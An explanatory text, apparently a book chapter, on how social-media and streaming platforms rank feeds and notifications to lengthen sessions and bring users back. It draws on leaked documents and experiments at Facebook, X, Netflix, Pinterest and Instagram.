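Smith's article gave no numbers for the four values, so the formula doesn't show whether a comment counted for more than, say, half a minute of viewing. But it does show that TikTok's engineers thought about ranking in the same way as Twitter's. The main difference is that two of the four terms concern playing the video, as one would expect in an app where videos play automatically.

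### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook reorganized its News Feed around what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said he wanted people to have more contact with friends and family and spend less time passively watching videos. He expected time on the site to fall as a result.

The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021) describes another motive, based on documents that Frances Haugen leaked. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been posting less of their own material for years, and staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

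Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points. A like earned one point, and a reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five. A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points based on whether the two people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Facebook used these points to measure whether the change was working, so they counted interactions that had already happened. The ranking favored posts that Facebook's models predicted would earn points. Before any multipliers, a holiday photo with 40 likes earned 40 points, while a political post with five likes and four long, angry comments earned 125. A formula of this kind gives an angry comment from a stranger the same credit as a happy one from a cousin, except for any difference made by the multiplier for closeness.

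Facebook's researchers soon reported side effects of the new weights, finding that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in several European countries told the company that the change had pushed them toward attacks. One party's team in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 percent, and blamed the algorithm. That is one team's estimate rather than a measurement, and parties have an interest in blaming someone else for their tone. But they were describing a change in what they posted in response to the new weights, which no test on viewers could have detected.

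The revisions are better evidence, because Facebook could compare the feed before and after them. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Washington Post, 2021) traces them through leaked documents. In 2017 Facebook gave reaction emojis five times the weight of a like. It cut that weight to four times a like in 2018 and later to one and a half. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. In September 2020 the company cut the angry reaction's weight to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each.

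After the change, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. The change came three years after the first warnings, partly because people at Facebook expected it to reduce activity.

The angry reaction was also the least used of the emojis. A 2020 document lists 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 63 billion likes. At five points each, the angry reactions would have added up to about 2.1 billion points, or 3 percent of the total from likes, but their weight still mattered because they were concentrated on certain posts.

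Facebook's score also rewarded a post for the interactions it was predicted to get after the viewer reshared it. Staff proposed removing this reward. Facebook did so for civic and health content in spring 2020, but according to an internal account of a meeting, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions (MSI).

Facebook still combines many predictions. One listed in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* is how long a person will spend looking at a post. According to the same page, users can also temporarily raise or lower the score of a post and others like it by clicking "Show more" or "Show less".

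### Adjustments after the sum

Adding up scores post by post assumes that the value of one post doesn't depend on the others. TikTok's document describes two cases where it does. If the app keeps showing someone the same kind of video, he gets bored and closes the app, so ten such videos together are worth less than the sum of their separate values. Videos can also be worth more together, as when a creator's running jokes make sense only to people who have watched several of her videos. The document suggests adding terms to the formula for both cases, or using a separate step to spread similar videos out.

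X deals with repetition after it has computed the sum. Before applying any discounts, though, it compresses negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, keeping their order. Without this step the discounts would backfire, because multiplying −0.10 by 0.75 gives −0.075, which is a better score. After that, X may lift one post from a small account, as described earlier, and then turns to posts by the same author. Their scores get the multiplier

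0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

where k is the number of posts by that author already ranked above. The author's top post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5 percent, the third 43.75 percent, and no post drops below 25 percent. Foreground Digital points out that this applies only to posts in the same batch, so it costs an author nothing to post again some hours later.

X then multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author or if the post is a reply or repost.

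In the earlier example, post B scored 0.1232 and post A scored 0.0766. If B comes from a stranger, its score falls to 0.0924 and it still ranks above A. If B is the second post in the batch by an author the viewer follows, its score falls to 0.0770, barely above A's. If B is a stranger's second post in the batch, its score falls to 0.0578 and it ranks below A.

The last adjustment concerns posts that resemble one another whoever wrote them. Since Phoenix can't allow for this, X applies a determinantal point process, a method for choosing a set whose members are both good and different, to roughly the top 150 posts. In the textbook form, the value of choosing two posts together is

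q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

where q₁ and q₂ are their scores and s is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Two posts about the same flood, with a similarity of 0.9, keep only 19 percent of the value they would have if they were unrelated. A flood post and a recipe with a similarity of 0.1 keep 99 percent. The recipe is then the better companion for the first flood post as long as its score is at least 44 percent of the second flood post's.

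X adds a setting between 0 and 1 that adjusts the balance between score and variety. In August, it was 0.65. After the method chooses the posts, X sorts them by score again.

This order still changes slightly before the viewer sees it. X selects 50 posts but shows 35, because a separate system may still remove some for spam or abuse. That system applies stricter rules to authors the viewer doesn't follow. X can also move posts around so that adverts appear only next to posts it considers safe for brands.

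All of these steps lower the feed's total predicted engagement compared with taking the highest-scoring posts. The company would have no reason to use these steps if the scores measured exactly what it wanted from a whole feed.

### The mutual-follow test

In July 2026 X changed the weight it gave to mutuals, meaning accounts that follow each other, and measured the drawbacks. Nikita Bier, then head of product, announced "a small tweak" that would show people's posts more to their mutuals. He said the algorithm had been missing this information, so friends turned up less often in each other's replies. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes him as saying the reply section had come to feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize."

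The change adds 15 to the weight on replies when the post is an original by a mutual, raising it from 5 to 20. The boost to a friend's post therefore depends on the predicted chance that the viewer will reply. If a stranger's provocative post has a 4 percent chance of a reply and a friend's post has a 1 percent chance, the stranger's post scores 5 × 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.15 on replies alone. The change raises the friend's score from 0.05 to 0.20, which puts it ahead of the stranger's.

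In X's test, users wrote 1.8 percent more original posts and spent 0.13 percent less time on the platform, or a little over two seconds less per day for someone who uses X for half an hour a day. Neither figure measures return visits. X kept the change, in effect giving up about 0.07 percent of time spent for each 1 percent increase in original posts. The test may understate the benefit of the change, because people outside the test group can also read the extra posts, and comparing the two groups doesn't capture that benefit.

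Bier later claimed a much larger benefit in response to a study of 715 American users. The study used data from September and October 2024 and found that people's replies often went to posts at odds with their own stated values, although replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Bier agreed the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and said a "15x boost" for friends' posts had cut it by an order of magnitude. The published code adds 15 to the weight, which makes it four times as large, and Bier gave no data for the tenfold reduction.

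A little independent evidence suggests that the mix of posts changed. thezvi found that accounts he followed supplied 37 percent of the first 300 items in his feed after the change, up from 27 percent in April. That is one person's feed, and X may have changed other things in those three months.

### Why the best weights are hard to find

A company can't tell which weights will bring the most people back just by finding the actions that go with frequent visits in its logs. People who reply a lot come back more, but they may reply a lot because they already like the site. Showing more argumentative posts to someone who visits once a week won't necessarily make them visit daily, and might well put them off.

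An A/B test of different weights avoids this problem, but the effects are very small. The number of users needed to detect a difference between groups grows with the inverse square of that difference. If half a million users per group can reveal a difference of 0.2 percentage points in daily visits, a difference of 0.05 points takes sixteen times as many, or eight million per group. Running the test longer is of limited help, because the same people tend to come back each day and their later visits add little new information.

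The gaps also shrink as the weights improve. Suppose that retention R is highest when the weight on replies is w*. Close to a smooth maximum,

R(w) ≈ R(w*) − c(w − w*)²

for some constant c. If a weight that is 4 too high costs 0.2 points of retention, one that is 2 too high costs only 0.05. Halving the remaining error therefore makes its effect four times smaller and the necessary test sixteen times larger. A team can find out fairly cheaply that a weight is badly wrong, but it may never find out whether 5 is better than 6.

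When a weight is near the value that maximizes retention, a company can change it for other reasons and lose very little retention. Facebook's removal of the angry reaction from its score may be an example, since it changed the content of the feed but apparently didn't affect activity.

The number of weights also makes tuning difficult. The best weight on replies depends on the weight on likes, so tuning them one at a time can miss the best combination. Trying three values for each of just ten weights would require 59,049 versions of the feed, and Phoenix makes about sixty predictions. In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2019), Letham, Karrer, Ottoni and Bakshy describe a method that needs far fewer. They fit a smooth statistical surface to the results of a small batch of tests, use it to pick the most promising settings for the next batch, and repeat. They applied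 the method to a ranking system at Facebook. It reduces the number of tests by assuming that similar settings give similar results, but each result is still as noisy as before. For an outcome such as retention, where effects are small and slow to appear, the surface may mostly reflect noise.

A good set of weights may not stay good, because retraining can change the model's calibration. Between August and December, X raised the penalty for "not interested" four times, by 10, 10, 1.5 and 5 percent. These changes look more like repeated small adjustments than like solving for an optimum.

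Writers also adapt to the weights, which a test on a small share of viewers can't show. Once the platform weights replies more heavily for every viewer, writers learn that questions and provocations reach more people, and they write more of them. The Polish party's team described doing this on Facebook, and X's labels for reply bait address the same behavior. The weight that did best in the test then applies to a different mix of posts than the one tested.

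## How ranking lengthens a session

The value function scores items one at a time, but a session continues or ends between items. When Juan finishes a post, he either scrolls to the next one or puts his phone away. Suppose he continues with the same probability p every time. He sees the first item for certain, the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of items is therefore

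1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

If the chance that Juan continues after each item is p = 0.95, he sees 20 items on average. At p = 0.96 he sees 25, so a one-point rise that he wouldn't notice makes his average session a quarter longer. The same rise has a larger effect on sessions that are already long, since going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the average from 50 items to 100.

### Where the simple model fails

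Viewers differ in how likely they are to continue, and the ones who stay longest have the most effect on average session length. If half of a site's viewers continue after each item with probability 0.90 and half with 0.98, the average session is 30 items. Putting their average probability, 0.94, into the formula gives only about 17.

*Learning in situ* (2019) describes an experiment that compared video delivery algorithms on a player called Puffer. The algorithms set the picture quality to suit each viewer's connection, and viewers weren't told which one they had. Sessions with the best algorithm were 10 to 20 percent longer on average, and the whole difference came from the longest 5 percent of sessions, those over two and a half hours. If the chance of continuing to watch had risen equally at every point, shorter sessions would have lengthened too. The researchers could not explain the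 pattern, but better recommendations cannot be the cause, because the algorithms only changed how the video was delivered.

Events outside the app also end sessions. If Juan has a 3 percent chance of being interrupted after each item, for example by reaching his bus stop, his sessions will average only about 33 items even if he never chooses to leave.

The model also measures session length in items rather than minutes. Someone who skips twenty dull videos in a minute sees more items than someone who spends ten minutes watching two good ones, so a better feed can reduce the number of items in a session and still make it last longer.

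### Strong items first

Putting the best posts first keeps more people in the feed for longer, even if the posts don't change. In a hypothetical feed of ten posts, 2 percent of the remaining viewers leave after each of five strong posts, and 10 percent leave after each of five weak ones. The average viewer sees 8.5 posts if the strong ones come first, but only 6.9 if the weak ones do. In both cases, 53 percent of viewers remain after the tenth post, but those who leave do so later when the strong posts come first.

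A large platform has more than ten posts to choose from, so it can also leave out the weak ones. That helps only if it can identify which posts are strong for this viewer at this moment.

### Updating within the session

The simplest way to use Juan's latest actions is to add them to the model's inputs. If he has watched three baking videos in the past five minutes, those views are in the history that X's Phoenix model uses when it next ranks his feed. The model's parameters stay the same. Netflix tells its members that titles they engaged with recently count for more than those they engaged with earlier.

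*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, built to update its recommendation model's parameters within minutes of a user's action. A program matches each logged action with the features recorded for that item and sends the pair to a training copy of the model. The training copy learns from the pair and sends its updated parameters to the copy that serves users.

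The full model takes up several terabytes, far too much to replace every minute. But only a small share of users and items produce new data in any one minute, so Monolith transfers only the vectors that have changed. In the paper's example, 100,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers each come to about 400 megabytes a minute. The neural network's weights change more slowly, and the system transfers them once a day. If a new video starts to hold viewers' attention, the system can use its updated vector a few minutes later to rank the video for people who have not yet seen it.

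Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of updating the model by its prediction accuracy, defined as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click. On a public set of advertising records, this was about 79.4 percent without updates, 79.66 percent with updates every five hours, 79.78 percent with hourly updates and 79.80 percent with updates every half hour. Updating every five hours gave most of the gain, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added very little. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved the same measure by 14 to 18 percent. Neither test measured how long people stayed, so longer sessions are only a plausible result of the better predictions.

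### New interests

A feed that shows Juan only football will run out of good football videos, or he will tire of them. But videos on a new topic will usually interest him less.

Suppose a football fan ends his session after 5 percent of football videos but after 8 percent of videos on woodworking, a new topic the system is testing. There is a one in ten chance that he likes woodworking, and if he does, mixing it in cuts his exit rate to 4 percent from then on. If the system shows him another football video, he will see an average of 0.95 × 20 = 19.0 more items afterwards. If it shows him a woodworking video, the average is 0.92 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 25) = 18.9. On these invented numbers, the test slightly shortens the current session. But if any liking for woodworking lasts beyond today, the test adds an average of half an item to every later session, so one return visit more than makes up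 for the loss. A system that maximized only the current session would therefore test too few new topics.

### Spacing similar items

According to TikTok's leaked document, similar videos should be spread out so that viewers don't get bored, and X lowers the scores of posts that resemble one another. However, *WatchLens* (Kim and Lee, 2026) found that similar videos kept people watching longer.

Kim and Lee had thirty university students use a short-video site for four days. They kept the home feed and layout the same and changed only the suggestions next to the video that was playing. For two days the suggestions came from the same category as that video, and for the other two they were spread evenly across five categories. Half the students had the varied suggestions first. Median watching time per session was 1,078.5 seconds with similar suggestions and 700.2 seconds with varied ones, while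 the median number of videos was 25 and 23. Students left the site after 2.5 percent of videos with similar suggestions and 3.0 percent with varied ones, rates that Kim and Lee call comparable. Most of the extra time therefore came from watching each video for longer.

The result is weaker evidence against spacing than it seems, because the experiment mainly compared relevant suggestions with less relevant ones. A student who clicked on a cooking video had shown an interest in cooking, but the varied list then gave about four places in five to other subjects. X's method, by contrast, chooses among posts that have all scored well for the viewer. The students also had to use the site for at least 20 minutes a day, so they were not entirely free to leave. A later section describes Pinterest's test of the effect of variety over a longer period.

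### How Netflix orders rows and titles

Netflix arranges its homepage in rows of titles, which lets it offer variety without mixing everything together. *Learning a Personalized Homepage*, a post on the company's engineering blog, points out that in a varied list, titles that suit the viewer's current mood can get lost among those that don't. With rows, someone who wants a comedy can skip a whole row of thrillers.

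The order of titles matters because Netflix members give up quickly. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) cites consumer research in which a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing. By then the member had looked at 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them in detail.

At that time a homepage had about 40 rows of up to 75 videos each. One algorithm ranked the catalog for each member by a mix of personal taste and general popularity, and this ranking set the order within genre rows. Another ordered the Continue Watching row by how likely it was that the member meant to resume each title, based on clues such as how long ago they had stopped and whether they had stopped in the middle or near the end. A third chose the rows from tens of thousands of candidates and ordered them to make the page relevant and diverse.

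*GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a single transformer that builds the whole page in reading order, choosing a row, then the titles in it from left to right, then the next row. At each step it estimates the value of every permitted choice, given the member's history and what is already on the page, and picks the one with the highest estimate. To save time, it chooses only the first few titles in each row one by one, since these get the most attention, and fills in the rest together.

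The estimated value reflects how much a member is likely to engage with a title, as well as the chance that they play it. In training, titles the member engaged with are positive examples and titles they abandoned are negative ones. Each example has a weight, so a series that someone finished in one night counts for more than a film they watched for ten minutes.

The model also adjusts its recommendations during a visit. Netflix generates the page a few rows at a time, and before each new batch the model receives the earlier rows and the member's actions on them. In live tests, these actions quickly changed the next recommendations, and the effect faded after a day or two.

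In a 14-day A/B test, the best of five versions raised the engagement measure that Netflix uses for launch decisions by 0.24 percent. Wang and colleagues call this one of the largest gains from an algorithm in recent years, but they do not define the measure.

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) give more detail about an earlier set of improvements in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. For 60 days in 2025, Netflix withheld all changes to its recommendation algorithms from some of the 8.5 million subscribers in the experiment. Those who received the changes watched 0.37 percent more hours and had 0.21 percent more days with at least one play. Dividing these figures suggests that they watched about 0.16 percent more per active day, or about six seconds more for someone who watches an hour a day. Plays per visit, counting only the first play of each session, rose by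 0.47 percent, so some of the effect came from visits that would otherwise have ended without a play.

### Ranking for the whole session

The methods described so far mostly score an item by what the viewer will do with it. Reinforcement learning trains a system on the total reward from a series of choices, so it can also credit an item for what happens afterwards. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a video feed at Pinterest, a site where people save images and videos to collections.

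Their system estimates the value of showing a video as the expected value of

r₀ + 0.75 r₁ + 0.75² r₂ + 0.75³ r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward from this video, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on until the viewer leaves. The reward is the predicted probability that the viewer saves the video.

Suppose video A has a 3 percent chance of a save but half of viewers leave after it, while video B has a 2 percent chance and only a tenth leave. If the rest of a session is worth 0.08 when the next video appears, A is worth 0.03 + 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.060 and B is worth 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.074. RecoMind therefore shows B, while a feed that ranks videos only by their own chance of a save shows A.

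Because the factor is 0.75, the system optimizes mainly for the next few videos. The first four carry more than two-thirds of the total weight, and a save ten videos later counts for only 6 percent as much as a save now.

A system that learns by trial and error would show people many bad videos, so the team trained it on simulated users. For the users' responses, they used predictions from an existing model, trained on 700 million sessions, that predicted saves, watches, hides and exits. When the model predicted an exit, the simulated session ended. The new system usually chose the video with the highest estimated value, but one time in five it sampled from the top quarter of candidates to find out whether something else worked better.

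Pinterest then tested the result on 40 million users. The comparison feed ranked videos by the predicted chance of a save alone.

| Outcome | Change with RecoMind |
|---|---|
| Videos watched | +8.85% |
| Videos watched for at least 10 seconds | +15.81% |
| Videos saved | +3.69% |
| Sessions with at least 1 interaction | +1.74% |
| Sessions with at least 2 | +3.11% |
| Sessions with at least 3 | +3.52% |
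| Sessions with at least 10 | +4.71% |

The last four rows show that people became more likely to continue, mostly at the start of sessions. Among sessions with one interaction, the share that reached a second rose by about 1.3 percent. From the third interaction to the tenth, the gain was about 1.2 percent over seven steps, or less than 0.2 percent per step. A model with one constant p would not capture this difference between early and later interactions.

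Viewing also grew faster than saving, even though the system was trained only to increase saves. People saved about 5 percent fewer of the videos they watched. This makes sense if the system learned to lengthen sessions because longer sessions give people more chances to save something.

The gain would probably be smaller against a stronger comparison, since a feed ranked by saves alone was unlikely to produce the most viewing. Large platforms combine many predictions, including watch time. Ben Ayed and colleagues found no change in the diversity of the videos and did not report whether users came back more often.

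Netflix has tried reinforcement learning on whole homepages, but so far only on stored data. The pages became more varied even though the training did not reward variety, which suggests that repeating similar titles lowers a page's predicted total reward. Wang and colleagues caution that the predicted improvement means little because the same model was used to train the system and to score its pages.

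### Endless scroll and autoplay

Researchers use the term "stopping cues" for points that prompt people to consider doing something else, such as the last page of a magazine or the "next" button at the bottom of an old-fashioned website. Endless scroll removes these cues by loading more posts before the viewer reaches the bottom. Autoplay starts another video when one ends. On Netflix, this happens after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes.

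These features continue a session when the viewer does nothing. Of 100 people who finish an episode, 60 might press a button to see another, 25 might press a button to stop, and 15 might do neither. Autoplay would raise the number who continue from 60 to 75 by including those 15. If the same shares held after every episode, the average session would grow from 2.5 episodes to 4, even though no one liked the series more.

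Removing the choice of what to watch also makes ranking easier. A video on a page of thumbnails has to attract a click, whereas one that starts as soon as the viewer swipes only has to keep the viewer from leaving.

### The Netflix autoplay experiment

In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when people turn autoplay off. They recruited 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never disabled autoplay. A randomly chosen half turned it off for 10 to 17 days, and the other half left it on. A browser extension checked the setting. Afterwards, participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and shared them so the researchers could compare the study period with the previous six months. The researchers defined a session as any run of viewing with gaps of less than ten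 minutes.

Turning autoplay off shortened the average session by 17.6 minutes relative to the control group (p = 0.013), nearly a third of the pre-study average of 55.9 minutes. It also reduced daily viewing by 21 minutes and lengthened the gap between episodes by about 24 seconds. There was no detectable change in the time between sessions.

Schaffner says in a University of Chicago account that platforms try to minimize friction so that viewers have few opportunities to stop watching. Some participants described a similar effect, including one who said that having to reach for the remote made them notice they were on their third episode.

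The direction of the result is believable, but its size is uncertain. The researchers estimated chance variation by comparing the study period with 164 earlier eleven-day periods. These overlap heavily, and six months contain only about sixteen separate periods of that length, so the p-value looks more precise than it is. Participants also knew which setting they had. Netflix's records include video that played while nobody was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep, and autoplay can start another episode after someone has dozed off, so part of the 17.6 minutes may be video that nobody saw.

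About half of the people who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off.

### Ranking and interface effects compared

On Netflix, the measured effects of autoplay (21 minutes a day) and better ranking (six seconds) are not directly comparable. Schaffner and colleagues switched autoplay off completely, while Aridor and colleagues measured two months of refinements to a recommender that was already good. Removing Netflix's recommendations altogether would surely reduce viewing by more than six seconds.

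The autoplay result is also weak evidence about ranked feeds, because Netflix usually plays the next episode of the same series. Series made up 86 percent of the participants' viewing time before the study. On TikTok or YouTube Shorts, the ranking system chooses the next video. Autoplay might matter less there, because a stranger's video gives people less reason to stay than an unfinished story, or it might matter more, because each video is so short. Schaffner and colleagues left the effect of endless scroll to later research.

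The evidence that ranking lengthens sessions comes from experiments that kept the interface the same. Pinterest's users had the same video feed under both rankings, and the students in Kim and Lee's experiment had to click on every suggestion they watched, so ranking can lengthen a session without autoplay. Measuring how much ranking and autoplay strengthen each other would take an experiment with four groups that tests each of two rankings with and without autoplay.

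## How ranking brings people back

The order of a feed can't affect users while the app is closed. Whether they return the next day depends partly on how good their last session was, how automatic their visits have become, what they saved for later and how much the system learned about them. Between visits, the company can send them notifications, and friends may reply to their posts.

### What viewers come to expect

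People can't see tomorrow's feed before they open it, so they guess how good it will be from earlier sessions. Suppose Juan is used to sessions worth 50 points to him, and a better ranking raises them to 55. If each session moves his expectation a tenth of the way toward what he just experienced, he will expect 50.5 after one session and about 52.6 after seven. He may therefore not start visiting more often until some weeks after the feed improves.

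In a test, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately made its results less relevant. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that people worked harder at rewording their searches, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. People usually come to a search engine with a task, so they may notice bad results sooner than a dull feed. But YouTube also saw a gradual effect when it made the recommendations on its home page more varied. More people watched at least one video a day, and the effect kept growing during a test of more than four months.

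Sigerson and colleagues base their paper on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants reported that when a social platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches its final value L exponentially, its size after t days is

effect = L × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

The effect is 15 percent of its eventual size, L, after one week and 28 percent after two. If a change will eventually bring back two more people per thousand, the difference on day 14 would be about half a person per thousand, and a test would need roughly 13 times as many users to detect it as to detect the full effect.

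### Habit

Repeated use can also make people open an app without thinking much about what they will find. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the best evidence for this, an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use.

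Paying people to use these apps less reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. They still spent 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The remaining gap suggests that using these apps less in one month makes people use them less in the next.

The same figures give a rough idea of how habit would enlarge a permanent change. In a simplified version of the model in the paper, the change in use x depends on a stock of habit s, which past use builds up and which fades with time:

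x = direct effect + ζs

next period's s = ρ(s + x)

Each period lasts three weeks, and the direct effect is zero once the payments stop. The fall from 56 minutes to 19 gives ρζ = 0.34, and the fall from 19 to 12 gives ρ(1 + ζ) = 0.63, so ρ is about 0.29. If a product change directly adds one minute a day and stays in place, the total gain rises toward

1 / (1 − ρζ/(1 − ρ)) = 1 / (1 − 0.34/0.71) ≈ 1.9 minutes

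A ranking improvement might therefore eventually add nearly twice as much time as it does at first. This assumes that the time ranking adds is as habit-forming as the time these payments removed, which the experiment did not test.

It also measured time rather than visits. A much smaller study of self-control on Facebook, *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), counted visits. One group saw reminders of their goals while using the site. Their median daily visits were 29.4 at the start and 9.8 after the reminders ended. This compares the group with its own past, so something other than the reminders may explain part of the fall.

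Allcott and colleagues also tested for self-control problems, meaning that people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits that blocked an app once the limit was reached. Although they weren't paid to do so, 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. Using their full model, which accounts for habit, the researchers attribute 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use, to self-control problems.

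Participants knew that habits would form but did little about it. Those who would receive a bonus for cutting down learned of it three weeks in advance, and they correctly predicted that its effects would last. If they had fully taken habit into account, they would have started cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier. Their actual response was at most 12 percent of what the model predicts in that case. Users therefore mostly ignore how today's visit affects next month's, but a company that tracks retention takes that effect into account.

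The participants were volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that short-video feeds have grown enormously since 2020. They add that habit formation doesn't necessarily make people worse off, since it can reflect beneficial learning.

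### Ranked notifications

A notification can bring someone back to an app on a day when they would otherwise have forgotten it. Facebook scores notifications much as it scores posts. According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, Facebook's models predict how likely a person is to click on a notification, to open the app after receiving it, and to turn push notifications off. The system decides separately whether to list a notification inside the app and whether to push it to the person's phone.

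The chance that someone clicks a notification is a poor predictor of whether it causes a visit. Suppose Ana opens Instagram on 95 percent of days without a reminder and 96 percent of days with one, while Ben opens it on 20 percent of days without a reminder and 26 percent of days with one. Ana clicks 30 percent of her reminders and Ben clicks 8 percent. A system that ranks by clicks will favor Ana, although a hundred reminders add only one active day for her and six for Ben.

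Meta (2022) describes how Instagram estimated this difference for a daily digest of new stories. It dropped half of the eligible notifications at random and used the results to train a model of

u = P(active | sent) − P(active | dropped)

Instagram then sent the digest only where u was high. This substantially reduced the number of notifications, with no decline in engagement.

Instagram later added a penalty for repetition, which Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) gives as

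score = R × (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …

Instagram lowers a notification's score if it resembles a recent one. It starts with R, the score from its engagement models, and multiplies it by (1 − wp) for each kind of similarity, such as having the same author or leading to the same part of the app. Here p is 1 if the notifications are similar in that respect and 0 if not, and w sets the size of the penalty. For example, if the penalties were 0.4 for the same author and 0.3 for the same part of the app, a second notification about one friend's stories would keep 42 percent of its score (0.6 × 0.7). Instagram reported fewer notifications and a higher click rate. This doesn't show that more people came back, because dropping the notifications people were least likely to click would raise the click rate by itself.

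For more than a year, Facebook tested sending fewer notifications by filtering out irrelevant ones. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. Sigerson and colleagues report this result but not the size of either change.

One possible reason for the reversal is that people who receive too many notifications turn them off. Suppose one kind of notification brings five extra visits for every hundred sent, but leads one recipient in a thousand to turn notifications off. If that person would otherwise have made three extra visits a month for another two years, the company loses 72 visits. Sending a hundred notifications therefore gains 5 visits now and loses 0.1 × 72 = 7.2 later. A two-week test would record the gain and almost none of the loss.

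Prompts can also have lasting positive effects. Pinterest tested badges, the small numbers on an app's icon, for more than a year. The badges raised daily active users by 7 percent soon after the test began, and the effect later shrank to 2.5 percent.

### Returning to saved items

Some people come back for a particular thing, such as a recipe they meant to cook. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop thought deliberate actions such as bookmarking tend to matter more for retention. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) used this idea to change Pinterest's Related Pins, the recommendations that appear when someone taps an image. Related Pins account for around half of the site's traffic.

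The existing model predicted taps, saves, visits to outside websites, and visits of more than 35 seconds. The team added a prediction that the user would save an item and then return to it, with a weight 1.27 times that of a save. Suppose a craft project has a 4 percent chance of a save, and people revisit 10 percent of such saves. A make-up idea has a 3.8 percent chance of a save, and people revisit 30 percent. Counting only these two terms, with a weight of 1 for saves, the scores are

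craft project = 0.04 + 1.27 × 0.004 = 0.045

make-up idea = 0.038 + 1.27 × 0.0114 = 0.052

The make-up idea now ranks first. On Pinterest, too, people often saved craft projects but seldom looked at them again. They revisited beauty items more, even though they saved them less often.

To train the model, the team used a definition of a revisit that included seeing the saved item again on one's profile the same day, which happened for 25.8 percent of saves, and tapping on it within a week, which happened for 9 percent. Only 4.3 percent of saves led to a tap on a later day, so at most about one in six positive training examples depended on the user returning on another day.

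Pinterest tested the new ranking from April 29 to June 26, 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Active users rose by a statistically significant 0.10 percent, and total time rose by 0.39 percent. The gain in active users is far smaller than the effect of the badges, but it came from a ranking change on one part of the site. Most of the extra time seems to have come from longer use on active days, since extra days would account for only about a quarter of it.

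The test shows that this ranking brings people back slightly more often, but it doesn't show that revisits to saved items are the reason. Saves rose by 0.94 percent and taps on saved items within a week by 1.18 percent, so extra saving could account for about four-fifths of the extra revisits. Jiang and colleagues also found that people who returned to a saved item sooner were active on more days in the following month, but they acknowledge that this may be because active people come back sooner.

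### A history that rivals lack

Every session adds to the data that the ranking system uses to predict what a user will like. A rival app starts with little or no data about that user, so their first sessions there are likely to be shorter, and they may give up on the new app before it has enough data to rank their feed as well.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines how a short change in the feed can affect later recommendations. For a week in spring 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform tried to persuade people to go to bed by raising the scores of clips in which celebrities told viewers to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user once they had received one of these clips. The researchers compared 100,000 users eligible for the boost with 100,000 who were not.

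The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect, raising late-night use by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. Total use stayed about 0.8 to 1.0 percent higher for six weeks after the boost ended. The system also recommended more videos on games, anime and sports and fewer on cars, books and news. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had underestimated some of viewers' tastes and corrected its estimates using their responses to the clips.

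Habit could produce much of the same pattern. About two-fifths of the increase in total use persisted after the campaign, similar to the one-third that persisted in the first weeks after Allcott and colleagues' payments ended. If more people were watching late at night, they may also have wanted different videos. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6 percent in the eight weeks after the campaign, compared with 3.9 percent for games, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that people liked celebrities.

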